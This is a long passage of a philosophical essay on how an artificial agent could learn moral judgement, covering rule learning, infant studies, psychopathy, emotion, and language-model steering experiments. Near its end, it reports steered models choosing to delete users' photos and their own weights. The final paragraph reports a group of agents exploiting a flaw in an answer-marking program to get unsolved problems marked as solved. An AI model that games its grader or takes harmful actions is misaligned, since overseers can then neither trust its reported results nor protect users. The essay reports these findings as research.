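Natural liberty could be dangerous in an android, because its neighbours may never have thought to forbid harmful acts such as pouring bleach into a fish tank. People seem to have a safeguard. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), Nichols and Gaus found that participants who had learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to infer liberty, but that the tendency weakened when an action was potentially harmful. To copy this safeguard, the android would have to evaluate the outcome of an unlisted act before deciding whether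 its rules permitted it.

### Choosing rules and building them

In every experiment so far, the learner chooses among rules that it can already formulate. The girl in the nursery can't favour "don't knock towers over" unless she can think about people causing things, and she can't restrict a rule to intended harm without the concept of an intention. Critics of Nichols argue that he has explained the easy part of moral learning. If a learner needs the concepts of agent, cause, intention and wrong before it can infer rules from statistical evidence, his theory doesn't explain where those concepts come from, and some of them might be inborn.

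Nichols concedes that he takes such concepts for granted. He replies that his theory aims to explain only certain parts of a moral system, such as act-based rules and the principle of liberty, and that his empiricism is about the learning *procedures*. A learner could be born with the concept of a cause without being born with any morality, since babies need that concept for non-moral purposes, such as making sense of a rattle.

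This is a good reply for causes, agents and intentions, because May's android has theory of mind and can predict outcomes, so it already has these concepts. Many other concepts can be built from simpler ones. Nobody is born with the concept of offside in football, but a child can build it from positions, players and the moment of a pass. Theft is similar, except that one of its parts is taking something *without permission*, and permission is a normative idea.

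The concepts that are hard to explain are therefore "forbidden" and "permitted". The learners in these experiments have to understand what it means to break a rule, and they couldn't get that idea from counting alone. But the idea isn't specifically moral. Chess has a rule against moving a rook diagonally, and the farm has a rule against mice entering the red barn. If children are born with a general concept of a rule, or with a readiness to form one, that doesn't refute May's proposal, because his android has to be able to sort acts under rules anyway.

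A related problem is the number of possible rules. "Don't knock towers over on weekdays" covers fewer incidents than "don't knock towers over", so if a child has only been told off on weekdays, the size principle favours the narrower rule. Children don't take this rule seriously, so something other than the size principle must exclude it. Similarly, the model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues learns how much weight people give to kin or to their own group, but it starts with principles about kin and groups already in place.

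Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) argue from problems like this that general-purpose reasoning is very weak, because the possibilities it has to search multiply out of control, and that the mind must supplement it with equipment for particular subjects. As evidence, they observe that programming computers with general methods of inference, and running them at enormous speed, had not made them intelligent. That evidence is now much weaker, because general methods for learning from data have since produced systems that write software and prove theorems. However, these systems aren't the logic programs that Cosmides and colleagues had in mind, and they needed enormous quantities of data, so the argument may still apply to a child, who has much less.

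A learner short of time and data doesn't need inborn structure that is specifically *moral*. A child who ignores weekdays when learning about towers also ignores them when learning whether stoves burn. In *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* (a different chapter from the one of that title by May, Haas and others), Joanna Demaree-Cotton and Guy Kahane report that recent research has moved from strong nativist assumptions towards an interest in moral learning. This shift is compatible with inborn structure of a more general kind.

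### From forbidden to wrong

Learning what is wrong involves more than learning what is forbidden. A school may forbid both hitting and wearing pyjamas, but children treat the two rules differently from an early age, which psychologists call the moral/conventional distinction. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and others ask children whether an act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Most children say that wearing pyjamas would be all right but hitting would still be wrong. People also tend to think moral violations are more serious than conventional ones, and to condemn them even in places where the rules may differ.

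Nichols has given two accounts of how people distinguish moral from conventional violations, and the earlier one is hard for a rationalist to use. In *Norms with feeling*, Nichols (2002) argued that making the distinction takes both information about which acts are prohibited and an emotional mechanism. If so, prohibitions that arouse some other strong feeling should also seem non-conventional. He tested this with disgusting behaviour, such as spitting at the table, and found that participants distinguished it from conventional violations in the same ways that they distinguished moral violations. Psychologists have looked for similar evidence in people with psychopathy, but they disagree about whether such people fail to make the moral/conventional distinction.

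The later account relies on evidence. As May describes it, a child in Australia might assume that July is a winter month everywhere, until she finds that people in films call it a summer month. The simplest explanation is that both are right about their own hemisphere. Disagreement about whether cousins may marry can likewise suggest that the answer is relative to a group, while agreement that stealing is wrong suggests that it is wrong for everyone. *Rational learners and metaethics*, by Ayars and Nichols, reports several experiments in which people used consensus to infer whether a claim was universally true.

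An android could collect evidence of consensus without feeling anything, but consensus alone doesn't correctly separate moral rules from other rules. Everyone agrees that bishops in chess move diagonally, and nobody thinks it immoral to play a variant in which they don't. A society can also be deeply divided over abortion while both sides regard it as a moral question. Agreement is some evidence of whether a claim holds everywhere, which is a different question from whether it is a moral claim.

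The android could do better by combining its three capacities. If the head teacher abolishes the rule about pyjamas, wearing them does no harm, but hitting still hurts if she abolishes the rule about that. An android that can predict both results, and gives some weight to the child who gets hit, has a reason to treat the first rule as dependent on authority and the second as independent of it. This would account for much of the distinction, but not for Nichols's spitting diner, who harms nobody. The android would have to learn from others that people object to him whatever the host says, or have something like disgust of its own.

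### Helpers and hinderers

Evidence from babies could bear on the dispute more directly, because babies have had little time to learn. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up, and another pushed it down. The researchers then offered the infants both characters. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. When the shape had no eyes and didn't seem to be trying to do anything, infants showed no such preference.

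Hamlin went on to run many related studies, and the title of her 2013 review, which Rottman cites, refers to "an innate moral core". Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed an alternative explanation in 2012. In the original display, the climber bounced up and down on reaching the top, and they reported that infants preferred whichever character appeared alongside the bouncing. Hamlin countered that the climber's eyes in their version had not pointed up the hill, so infants may not have understood what it wanted.

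ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories, then repeated the hill experiment on a much larger scale. The results, which Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published in 2024, covered 567 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, from 37 laboratories on five continents. In the version with a climber, 49% chose the helper. In a comparison version, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 56% chose the character that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance.

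The laboratories' results are far stronger evidence than the 2007 study of 28 infants, and they make a large, easily observed preference for helpers very unlikely, at least with this procedure. The laboratories showed the events on a screen, whereas the infants in 2007 watched real objects, and other displays may work better. Still, babies' choices now provide much weaker support for moral nativism.

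Mikhail's theory doesn't depend on these results. Inborn capacities can appear late, as adult teeth do, so children might have an inborn moral grammar that has no effect in the first year. A clear preference for helpers wouldn't have proved nativism either. By six months, babies have experienced people helping them and sometimes failing to, so they could have learned to like helpful characters. Liking the helper also isn't the same as judging that the hinderer did wrong. May's point about wildfires applies here, since a baby can prefer one thing to another without applying any rule.

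### Text that already contains morality

Language models can now explain the distinctions in this debate fairly fluently, such as the difference between killing and letting die, and apply them to cases that users have just made up, though they sometimes mishandle exceptions to rules. This supports Fu's conclusion, based on GPT-4, that a general learning system can pick up moral norms without an inborn moral faculty, at least with enough of the right data.

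Mikhail could accept this without changing his position, because his argument rests on how little evidence children have, and models have far more. By the age of about 12, a child has heard roughly 100 million words. Leading models train on trillions, including law reports, advice columns, and philosophy papers that state the principle of double effect outright. The people who wrote these texts already had moral concepts, and the model's success does not rule out that they were born with them.

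The verdicts in the text are also explicit, unlike the nursery teacher's. The girl has to work out from a few scoldings whether a rule covers letting towers fall. A language model has been trained on many discussions of whether letting something happen is as bad as doing it. When it draws the distinction correctly, it may not have made Nichols's inference.

Networks could be more useful as experimental subjects, because researchers can control all of their training text. It would be wrong to control which rules children learn in this way, but researchers could train two small networks on as many words as a child hears. The two sets of texts would be identical except that most rules in one would be act-based and most in the other consequence-based. The researchers would then describe one person breaking a new rule and ask each network how far the rule extended. If the networks gave opposite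 answers, general learning from a modest amount of text would be enough to produce the expectation that Ayars and Nichols describe. If both favoured act-based rules, something other than the proportion of rules in the text would have to explain it.

Testing whether a network could acquire the concept of wrongness itself would be much harder. Researchers would have to remove moral verdicts from the training text, and deleting words like "wrong" and "unfair" wouldn't be enough, because words like "thief", "bully" and "murder" also imply a verdict, as does a story in which a boy breaks a vase and then says he is sorry.

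## Whether moral judgement needs emotion

An android with all three of May's capacities could report that Grace thought the powder was poison, that poison would have killed whoever drank the coffee, and that poisoning people is against the rules. Sentimentalists think it could know all this and still not judge for itself that Grace did wrong.

### Hume's missing fact and Prinz's bananas

Hume asks his reader to examine any vicious act for the fact that makes it vicious. In the passage that May quotes, he says the vice "entirely escapes you" until you look inside yourself and find "a sentiment of disapprobation". An observer who examines Grace's act finds her belief, the spoon, the powder and the cup of coffee. Learning how the poison stops the heart would add to the description without making it a condemnation. Hume concludes that condemnation also requires a feeling in the observer.

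Sentimentalists often compare moral judgements with judgements of beauty. Anyone can accept that Tehran is the capital of Iran without feeling anything. But May admits that it is hard to imagine someone truly believing that the Yosemite valley is breathtakingly beautiful without ever having felt awe. Sentimentalists think that judging something unjust is more like the belief about Yosemite. Some, including Prinz, hold that emotions are part of the moral judgement itself, while others say only that they are its fundamental cause.

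Prinz compares a judge without feelings to a person who is blind. A woman blind from birth can correctly judge that ripe bananas are yellow, but she relies on what other people have seen. In the same way, an android without feelings could correctly judge that fraud is wrong, but its judgement would be borrowed, because it would depend on somebody else having felt compassion or indignation.

Borrowed judgements can be reliable, even about new cases. The blind woman could use a device that measures the wavelength of light to sort bananas that no sighted person had seen. But a sighted person had to decide which wavelengths count as yellow. Similarly, if feelings set the standard for wrongness, a language model trained on human verdicts depends on human feelings. It would then have trouble discovering that everyone who supplied those verdicts had felt too little about something, such as slavery.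 It might still meet May's standard for moral competence, which doesn't require feelings.

The comparison assumes that wrongness is like colour. Rationalists think it is more like the length of a hypotenuse, which someone can work out without ever having seen a triangle. Choosing between these views requires evidence about what feelings do when people make moral judgements.

### A bad smell and a bribe

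If feelings drive moral judgements, a feeling unrelated to an act might still change how people judge it. Psychologists have tested this by using a foul smell, a dirty desk or a bitter drink to disgust people before asking for their moral opinions. Wheatley and Haidt instead hypnotised participants to feel disgust when they read a particular word. These participants rated an act of bribery at 91 out of 100 for wrongness, compared with 79 in the control group. May points out that both groups condemned the bribe, so the disgust made a judgement harsher without reversing it.

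The effect is also much smaller overall than this example suggests. A meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin, which May cites, covered 51 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.11 of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, about 54% of disgusted participants would judge an act more harshly than the median undisgusted participant. The meta-analysis found no effect in the unpublished experiments alone.

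Nichols's finding that people treat disgusting behaviour, such as spitting at the table, much like a moral violation has also been questioned. Royzman and colleagues used a much larger sample and gave participants a disgust questionnaire two weeks before the moral questions, so that neither set of answers would affect the other. They could not reproduce the difference Nichols had found between people who are easily disgusted and people who aren't.

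These results count against the view that passing feelings have much influence on moral judgement, but they hardly affect Prinz's theory, which requires only a *disposition* to feel emotions such as guilt. A person who thinks stealing is wrong has that disposition whether or not the room smells. Studying people who lack such dispositions would be a better test of the theory.

### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy are typically callous and manipulative and feel little guilt, so sentimentalists would expect them to have a poor grasp of morality. In a 1995 study by Blair, imprisoned adults with psychopathy treated conventions as moral rules, rating them just as serious and independent of authority. By contrast, some autistic children can tell the two kinds of rule apart, which suggests that difficulty understanding other minds doesn't explain the prisoners' answers. But the prisoners may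 have condemned everything to show that they knew right from wrong.

In 2012, Aharoni and colleagues removed this incentive by telling inmates that the community regarded only half of the acts on a list as moral violations. Inmates with higher overall psychopathy scores were no worse at picking out those acts, but those with greater emotional deficits or more antisocial traits tended to do worse. Sentimentalists can cite the correlation with emotional deficits, but it only modestly supports the claim that moral judgement is impossible without emotion.

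Research on sacrificial dilemmas is also mixed. May describes one study in which inmates with psychopathy judged harm done at close range differently from other inmates, and two in which people with psychopathy gave roughly the usual answers. In one of the latter, by Glenn and colleagues, the participants with psychopathy had less activity than usual in the amygdala and more in a region associated with abstract reasoning. They may have reached ordinary verdicts by a less emotional route, as the android would have to. Prinz could answer that they had copied those verdicts from other people.

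Psychopathy affects much more than emotion, which makes it a poor test of what emotion contributes to moral judgement. May lists poor attention, delusions of grandeur and difficulty learning from punishment. He also cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which people with psychopathy and related disorders had trouble recognising sad and frightened faces. The psychologist Robert Hare describes a burglar with psychopathy who broke into a house he thought was empty, beat the elderly resident unconscious for refusing to "shut up", and then napped on the sofa until the police woke him. Although a lack of compassion might explain the beating, it doesn't explain why he risked arrest by sleeping at the scene.

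A child who can't pay attention, doesn't learn from punishment and fails to notice that another child is frightened will learn little about morality, even if she is capable of guilt. But the reason she doesn't learn from punishment may be that it doesn't feel bad enough. May calls this mixture of problems the entanglement of inference and affect, and doubts that psychopathy can show whether moral judgement depends on one or the other.

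### Elliot

Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, had grown up normally before he developed a brain tumour. The operation to remove it damaged his frontal lobe, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. He remained intelligent in many ways, but he could no longer manage his time or stay on task. He lost his job, and his relationships suffered. Another patient, Tammy Myers, damaged a neighbouring region in a motorcycle accident. She often spends all day on the sofa because she finds it agonising to decide what to do next.

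Damasio thinks such patients lack the gut feelings, which he calls somatic markers, that normally help people settle on a choice. Yet these patients tend to give typical answers when researchers ask them how somebody ought to choose in a hypothetical situation. May concludes that they still know right from wrong but struggle to combine their values into a decision about what to do now. He adds that later research suggests the damaged region is a hub where the brain weighs gut feelings against other considerations, rather than the source of those feelings.

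The preserved answers are evidence that an adult can make many moral judgements without the usual gut feelings, though perhaps not all of them. The nine patients with ventromedial damage who read the Grace stories judged that trying and failing to harm someone was less wrong than harming someone by accident.

Elliot also had decades of ordinary emotional life before his operation, so he may still draw on what he learned through emotion, just as a man who goes blind at forty still knows from his own experience that bananas are yellow. Research on people who suffered frontal damage early in life suggests that it impairs the development of moral judgement, as a sentimentalist would expect. May offers an explanation that rationalists can accept. Young children can't attend to everything around them and have few concepts to reason with, so emotions direct their attention to what matters. If this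 is the main reason children need emotions, engineers might be able to meet the need another way. An android that could already follow a conversation and keep track of everybody in the room might notice a cry without needing to feel upset by it.

### Affect outside morality

May's main reply to sentimentalists is that humans need affect for all kinds of thinking. In Capgras syndrome, for example, people see the faces of loved ones clearly but tend to lack the usual feeling of familiarity, and they claim that impostors have replaced their families. Their brains seem to have poor communication between the amygdala and the areas that process faces. Nobody concludes that recognising a family member is a matter of sentiment rather than reason. Classical sentimentalists say that moral judgement needs emotion in a way that other judgements don't, so evidence that all thinking needs affect doesn't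 support their view.

Guilt, compassion and moral disgust are full emotions rather than faint signals of significance. May argues that they commonly come after the judgement, and the EEG studies of disgust give this some support. He also cites research suggesting that people who give up meat for moral reasons are more likely to become disgusted by it than people who give it up for their health. The moral vegetarians' disgust seems to result from their beliefs.

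This reply has a weakness, because affect could be present in all thinking and still play a special role in moral thinking. People use their eyes both to read and to judge colours, but only reading can also be done by touch. The feeling missing in Capgras syndrome helps people identify a face that exists whether or not they have the feeling. But a sentimentalist can say that disapproval not only helps people notice that an act is wrong but also gives them the idea of wrongness.

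Kauppinen accepts that May has shown that many claims about the influence of affect are overblown, but argues that the findings are compatible with many of the key arguments for sentimentalism. This seems right. Suppose a vegetarian feels disgust only after judging that eating meat is wrong. If Adam Smith was right that the first perceptions of right and wrong require feeling, her judgement may still apply a belief about cruelty that she first formed through compassion. Studies of adults judging stories can't rule this out.

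Even if affect is learned, it may not be trustworthy. The philosophers James Woodward and Peter Railton and the neuroscientist John Allman have argued that sophisticated and rational learning systems produce people's moral intuitions. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* replies that this doesn't entitle philosophers to rely on their intuitions without giving reasons to trust them. Over twenty years, a recruiter may develop strong gut feelings about applicants without ever finding out how the people she turned away would have done. An android whose neighbours laughed whenever somebody bullied a weaker child could learn to feel, or to register, that bullying was good.

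### Bodies, rewards and learned values

Whether a machine could have the emotions that sentimentalists require depends on what emotions are. Prinz thinks they are bodily signals that represent a person's concerns. A language model has no pounding heart or tight stomach, so on this view it has no emotions, and all its moral judgements are borrowed. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks instead that emotions contain judgements about things that matter to a person's own well-being. A machine might be able to make such judgements. But May argues that if emotions are partly made of judgements, sentimentalists can no longer distinguish their view from rationalism just by saying that moral judgement rests on emotion.

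On May's own view, the android needs only something that marks what is significant quickly enough to guide thought. The values a language model learns during training match this more closely than the reward in reinforcement learning does, because they can still influence the model's choices after training. The reward is usually just a number that the training program uses to adjust the network, and a model in ordinary use receives none.

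Affect also applies to many subjects, whereas a learned value might concern only one kind of act. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes a relevant experiment, in which researchers rewarded and punished language models in a maze that had no emotional associations. They compared the activity inside the network on rewarded and punished paths to get a *direction*, which is a pattern of activity. They could then add this pattern to the network while it worked on something else, a technique called steering.

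Steering with the punishment direction made the models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more requests and express more uncertainty, even in tasks unrelated to the maze. It had these effects even in models that had never been in the maze. The direction also resembled the models' representations of negative emotions. The researchers conclude that reward uses a general representation, already in the model, of how well or badly things are going relative to its goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

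Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether such a state can influence a later choice. A model wrote short passages about two zones with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2. They then had it process the same text again while they added a positive or negative direction to the passages about one zone. Next, they switched the steering off and asked the model where it would like to continue. In five of seven models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone and negative steering made it less likely, although the text was identical. This is rather like a somatic marker, since a trace of an earlier state affects the choice without giving the model a stated reason.

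Berg and Kaiser could compare training stages in one model. The effect was nearly absent after the model had only learned to predict text, and emerged mainly when developers trained it to favour answers that people prefer. When given a tool that cleared the steering, the same model used it on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering and about 7% under random steering. Learned values can thus do some of what affect does for people without Elliot's brain damage. But a preference for K7 over M2 isn't a moral judgement.

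### Emotional language and moral ratings

Emotional language can change a model's moral verdicts. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, asked seven models to rate the moral acceptability of acts, such as buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter, from 1 to 7. The models rated the acts with and without a phrase such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse". The ratings of the small model Qwen-3-8B rose by 1.21 points on average with positive emotions and fell by 1.15 with negative ones, while GPT-5.1's rose by only 0.12 and fell by 0.24. Remorse tended to raise the ratings, perhaps because it suggests the person knows they did wrong.

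Some of these shifts may be reasonable, because acting out of anger is a different motive from acting out of love. But Saim and Jiang also used sets of claims with clear answers. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is your anniversary, but unreasonable to expect it because you cheated on him. Adding the same emotion to every claim in a set shouldn't make a model judge the unreasonable ones better than the reasonable ones, but it did in up to 20% of sets for the worst model and in 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1. When four people rated 100 of the everyday acts, their average ratings rose slightly with both positive and negative emotions, but four raters are too few to show how people in general respond.

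But the experiment changed the emotions of the person in the story, while sentimentalists care about the judge's emotions. Research on the inner workings of language models has come closer to studying those. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models process emotion mainly in particular layers, and *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traced circuits that produce emotional language and showed how to control them. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) points out that earlier studies used texts full of emotion words, so a model could have been detecting the word "furious" instead of recognising fury. It therefore also used clinical stories that imply an emotion without naming it.

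### The pain direction

The most direct evidence that changing an emotion-like state affects how a model treats others comes from Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*. They looked for a direction that represents pain, including grief and humiliation, and not just anything unpleasant. Their starting point was a subtraction:

pain direction = average activity for painful sentences − average activity for control sentences

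The controls included sentences about fear, anger and bodily sensations that don't hurt. The researchers then removed patterns that were prominent in the control sentences. They found a pain direction in all 25 models they examined. This direction was more active when a user insulted or manipulated the model than when a user described their own suffering, so it isn't much like compassion.

Tagliabue and colleagues then steered a version of Qwen 2.5 32B that they had trained to stop denying that it had feelings, and made it choose between two buttons. The table gives the percentage of trials in which it chose the first button. Steering in a random direction shows how much of the effect comes from merely disturbing the network.

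| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the model's own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Send the user a false answer, or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The model gained nothing by deleting the photos, and it was no more inclined to lie than before. It also answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly, compared with 137 when unsteered. Like Elliot, it seemed to keep its knowledge but made bad choices.

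Steering apparently drew the model towards the harmful button whichever question it was asked, which is evidence against the idea that pain made it cruel. Tagliabue and colleagues asked which button would be better to press and, separately, which would be worse. On 52% of prompts the steered model named the harmful button both times, and it never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. They therefore don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm.

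The effect also depended on artificially steering the model at a particular strength. At half that strength, most choices were close to normal, and at one and a half times that strength, they depended on the position of the button. Without steering, the model never chose to delete the photos in 560 choices where users insulted or manipulated it.

These experiments show that altering an emotion-like state can change whether a model chooses to do harm, but not that it changes what the model judges to be wrong. Adding pain is also a poor test of sentimentalism, which predicts what happens when guilt or indignation is missing. A more relevant test would be to suppress a model's representations of those emotions and then ask it about Grace. If it still condemned her for the attempted poisoning and excused the accident, it evidently didn't need those representations to reach the usual verdicts.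 Prinz could still say that the model had borrowed those verdicts, just as a blind person can correctly say that bananas are yellow without being able to see the colour.

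## What a social environment can teach an artificial agent

May expects his android to learn moral judgement among "other social creatures", but he doesn't say how they would help it learn. Suppose it moves into a house with four students. It could watch them and notice that whoever finishes the milk usually buys more. They could thank it when it buys milk and complain when it doesn't. They could tell it that whoever finishes the milk should replace it, perhaps with a reason. It could also take part in running the house by making promises, doing its share of the cleaning and arguing about what a fair share is.

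### Learning from people and learning about them

In *Is Morality a Gadget?* (2019), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes distinguishes learning *about* other people from learning *from* them. A child learns about people when she learns to recognise faces by looking at them, and it makes no difference whether those people are good at recognising faces themselves. She learns from people when she learns to read aloud, because they pass on a skill they already have. People who can't read couldn't teach her this, because they couldn't match the right sounds to the words on the page.

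Children could learn many moral lessons either by observing adults or from adults' reactions to them. Heyes discusses Hindu children who learn to bow to their elders. A child might watch adults and test her guesses about who gets a bow, which would work even if the adults bowed only to get what they wanted. But if they look pleased when she bows to the right person and uneasy when she bows to the wrong one, she is learning from them, because their reactions come from their own acceptance of the norm. They needn't intend to teach her, since norms can "leak" out of people, as Heyes puts it. In one study she describes, parents talked through a picture book with their four-year-olds. They were equally likely to say that people should help members of their own group and members of another group, but they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why people should help their own.

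The android in the student house could learn *about* the students, for example that a missing pint of milk spoils their breakfast. It would learn *from* them that borrowing milk is all right but borrowing cheese isn't. It could discover the spoiled breakfasts even if the students had terrible morals, but what it learned from them would include their moral blind spots.

Heyes also thinks praise and blame can have lasting effects on a learner who doesn't understand them. Other researchers had argued that a girl who treats her father's praise as just another reward would stop sharing her toys once he was no longer around. Heyes points out that rats and pigeons often keep doing what an experimenter rewarded long after the rewards stop, especially if the rewards were irregular. A father who is often out of the room also rewards sharing irregularly. The android might therefore go on buying milk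 for years after the students graduate. Heyes grants that such a habit isn't the same as learning a general norm of sharing.

Nobody knows how much children learn in each of these ways. Heyes complains that researchers on moral learning build too many models and collect too little information about what children experience. Engineers who wanted to copy a human childhood would therefore have a poor description to work from.

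### Railton's map of other people

Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, argues that general learning, applied to other people, gives children a basis for moral thought without an inborn moral faculty. He compares the child to a rat in a maze. The rat's brain builds a map that doesn't depend on where the rat is standing. While the rat rests, activity in its brain traces routes across this map, including shortcuts the rat has never taken.

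Railton thinks that a child builds a similar map of the people around her. If an adult gives treats to his favourites, and she is one of them today, it is still useful for her to notice the favouritism, because favourites change. So she has a practical reason to track how people treat one another as well as how they treat her. Such a map corrects for her own point of view, treats like cases alike, doesn't rest on anyone's authority, and represents harms as the people who suffer them experience them. Railton points out that very different moral theories require these features.

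Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests starting artificial agents off with curiosity and a readiness to trust and cooperate, which experience could then revise. An infant who refused to trust anyone without proof would never have the experiences that teach her whom to trust. Machines with this start could watch people for many hours, trying to predict what will happen in the next second and then the next minute, and later work alongside them as apprentices and partners. A self-driving car in a crowded car park, for example, has to work out what other drivers intend and balance pushing forward with giving way. Railton says he has no expertise in how to build such systems.

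Railton doesn't think that artificial agents would need feelings. A machine could infer people's inner states from their behaviour and give those people's goals "intrinsic weight" when comparing plans. But it isn't clear that social learning would supply this weight, since a con artist can understand a pensioner very well without caring about her. Railton observes that manipulative people can exploit a community that shares its knowledge, but that this doesn't mean they could build and sustain one. That gives a society a good reason to want few con artists, but it doesn't give an individual con artist a reason to stop.

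The readiness to cooperate may fill the gap, but designers who build it in are also building in some of the concern for others, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did with their learner's first attachment. Railton's evidence that people have this readiness from early in life is mixed. Some of it comes from Hamlin's studies of helpers and hinderers, whose results the 37 laboratories failed to reproduce. Railton also cites research in which toddlers tried to help a stranger finish a task without being promised a reward.

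Railton's polls of his own students suggest what people may learn from years of social life. About 75% say that a bystander should not push a man in front of a trolley to save five people. In a second case, a man across the track can't see the trolley coming. If the bystander beckons, the man will step onto the track and die, and his body will stop the trolley. Beckoning takes no muscular force, but 60% to 70% say the bystander shouldn't do it. In a third case, the bystander waves five workers off the track, and a man standing beside the track sees the wave, steps onto it and dies. Between 70% and 90% approve of waving.

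Most students would trust a roommate less for having pushed or beckoned, but not for having waved or thrown the switch. Railton suspects that their verdicts reflect a learned sense of what kind of person would do such a thing. Mikhail could say that the man's death is a means in the cases they condemn and a side effect in the others. Railton replies with a case in which the side track loops back to the main line and the trolley will stop only because it hits the man. About 80% of his students approve of throwing that switch, although the man's death is again a means. Railton calls these informal classroom polls only suggestive. If he is right, rules about acts would not be enough for the android, and it would need to know people well.

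### Disagreeing with the people who raised it

Railton claims that a learner of this kind can come to differ from its community. Three- and four-year-olds in several cultures will resist an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair. From about the age of six, some children in meat-eating families become vegetarians, even though the people closest to them have always shown them that people like them eat meat. These children cite animal suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do.

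These children may have learned the argument from somebody, at school or from a cartoon, but they still had to weigh it against their family's example. An android that grew up among the Mbuti would face a similar choice. It would learn the rule that stealing from villagers is fine, but its map would also show that a villager who loses his food goes as hungry as anyone else. If it treats like cases alike, it has grounds to object. Whether it would object depends on how much weight it gives to consistency compared with agreeing with its neighbours, and Railton offers no way to calculate that.

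Limited or biased experience can also mislead the learner. Railton thinks that children absorb their society's ranking of social groups from an unrepresentative sample of experience, and that members of a despised group often absorb society's low opinion of them. The best remedy seems to be new experience, especially working with people from other groups towards a common goal. He attributes the rapid change in attitudes to gay people partly to gay people becoming more open, which showed others that they had been working alongside gay people all along. An android that knew only four students would be learning from a very small sample.

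### Fairness that pays

Researchers have mostly studied how agents learn norms in settings far simpler than a shared house. One such setting is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. People often refuse low offers even though this costs them money. Haas (2020), in *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, proposes a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares, where an agent would learn to balance profit against fair dealing. The proposal is theoretical, without results from a trained agent.

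*Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) reports an experiment in which reinforcement learning agents trained by playing against a program that imitates how people respond to offers. The experiment used simulated people because they are cheaper and faster to work with than real ones. The agents learned to adapt to the simulated person's emotional state.

A completely selfish agent could learn this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has £10 to split with someone irritable, who accepts £1 only 10% of the time but accepts £4 90% of the time. Offering £1 earns the agent 0.1 × £9 = £0.90 on average, while offering £4 earns 0.9 × £6 = £5.40, so it will learn to make the more generous offer. If a cheerful person accepts £2 80% of the time, offering £2 earns 0.8 × £8 = £6.40 on average, more than the £6 it would keep if an offer of £4 were always accepted. The agent will therefore learn to give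 cheerful people less, which is shrewd bargaining but which few people would call fair.

Taking away the other player's right to refuse an offer would help to show whether an agent shares because sharing pays or because it values fairness for its own sake. An agent that had only learned what pays would soon keep all the money, while one that valued fairness would go on sharing. Researchers would still have to explain where the second agent got that value.

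### Helping across a desert

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, tested whether agents would keep helping as they had to give up more to do so. They give the example of a man who volunteers at a charity while on a date. If he stops as soon as his date leaves, he was probably volunteering to impress them.

The simulated world contains red and yellow fruit and two agents. The tall agent can reach every fruit and digest both kinds, but it can't tell the colours apart. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and fails in 70% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. By trying to grab a fruit, it can show the tall agent which one it wants. The tall agent helps by picking a yellow fruit that the short agent has failed to get and dropping it for the short agent to eat. A desert separates the red fruit from the yellow, and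 the wider the desert is, the more eating time the tall agent loses by crossing it to help.

The agents used a general learning method with nothing in it dedicated to morality. At each step, the tall agent's reward was

r − β × max(T − S, 0)

Here r is the reward for what the agent has just eaten. T and S are running totals of what the tall and short agents have eaten. These totals fade over time, so a fruit eaten 27 steps ago counts about half as much as a fresh one. If T is 6 and S is 2, a tall agent with a β of 0.75 loses 3 points for being ahead, while one with a β of 0.25 loses 1.

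Mao and colleagues trained tall agents with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, then tested them with deserts of various widths, some wider than any in training. As the desert widened, the agent with β at 0.75 consistently helped more than the one at 0.5, and the one at 0.25 stopped helping altogether.

Mao and colleagues draw no conclusion about these agents' moral cognition, since an agent might keep helping only because it is inflexible. To rule this out, they would have to show that the agent readily gives up a morally neutral activity when continuing requires a greater sacrifice, and they didn't run that comparison. They also doubt that the agents would behave differently if the short agent were gone.

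The reward also isn't quite concern for others. It gives the tall agent no reason to help a partner that already eats as well as it does, and the tall agent can narrow the gap by going hungry. More importantly, the researchers chose β, so the tall agents didn't learn to mind the short agent's hunger by living beside it. They did learn from experience how to help and when helping was worth the trip.

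Agents can also learn by enforcing rules on one another. In a 2022 study that Mao and colleagues cite, Raphael Köster and others found that artificial agents got better at learning to obey and enforce rules when some of the rules were pointless. Students who correct the android about how to load the dishwasher may therefore be helping it learn to follow rules in general.

### When the neighbours are machines

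Some of the social creatures around the android might be other machines, and by 2026 researchers were studying large groups of language models working together. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems. After about an hour they had correctly solved 37, and then one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the program that marked the answers. In 27 minutes, the trick spread through the group's shared library and the agents used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant to use it at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

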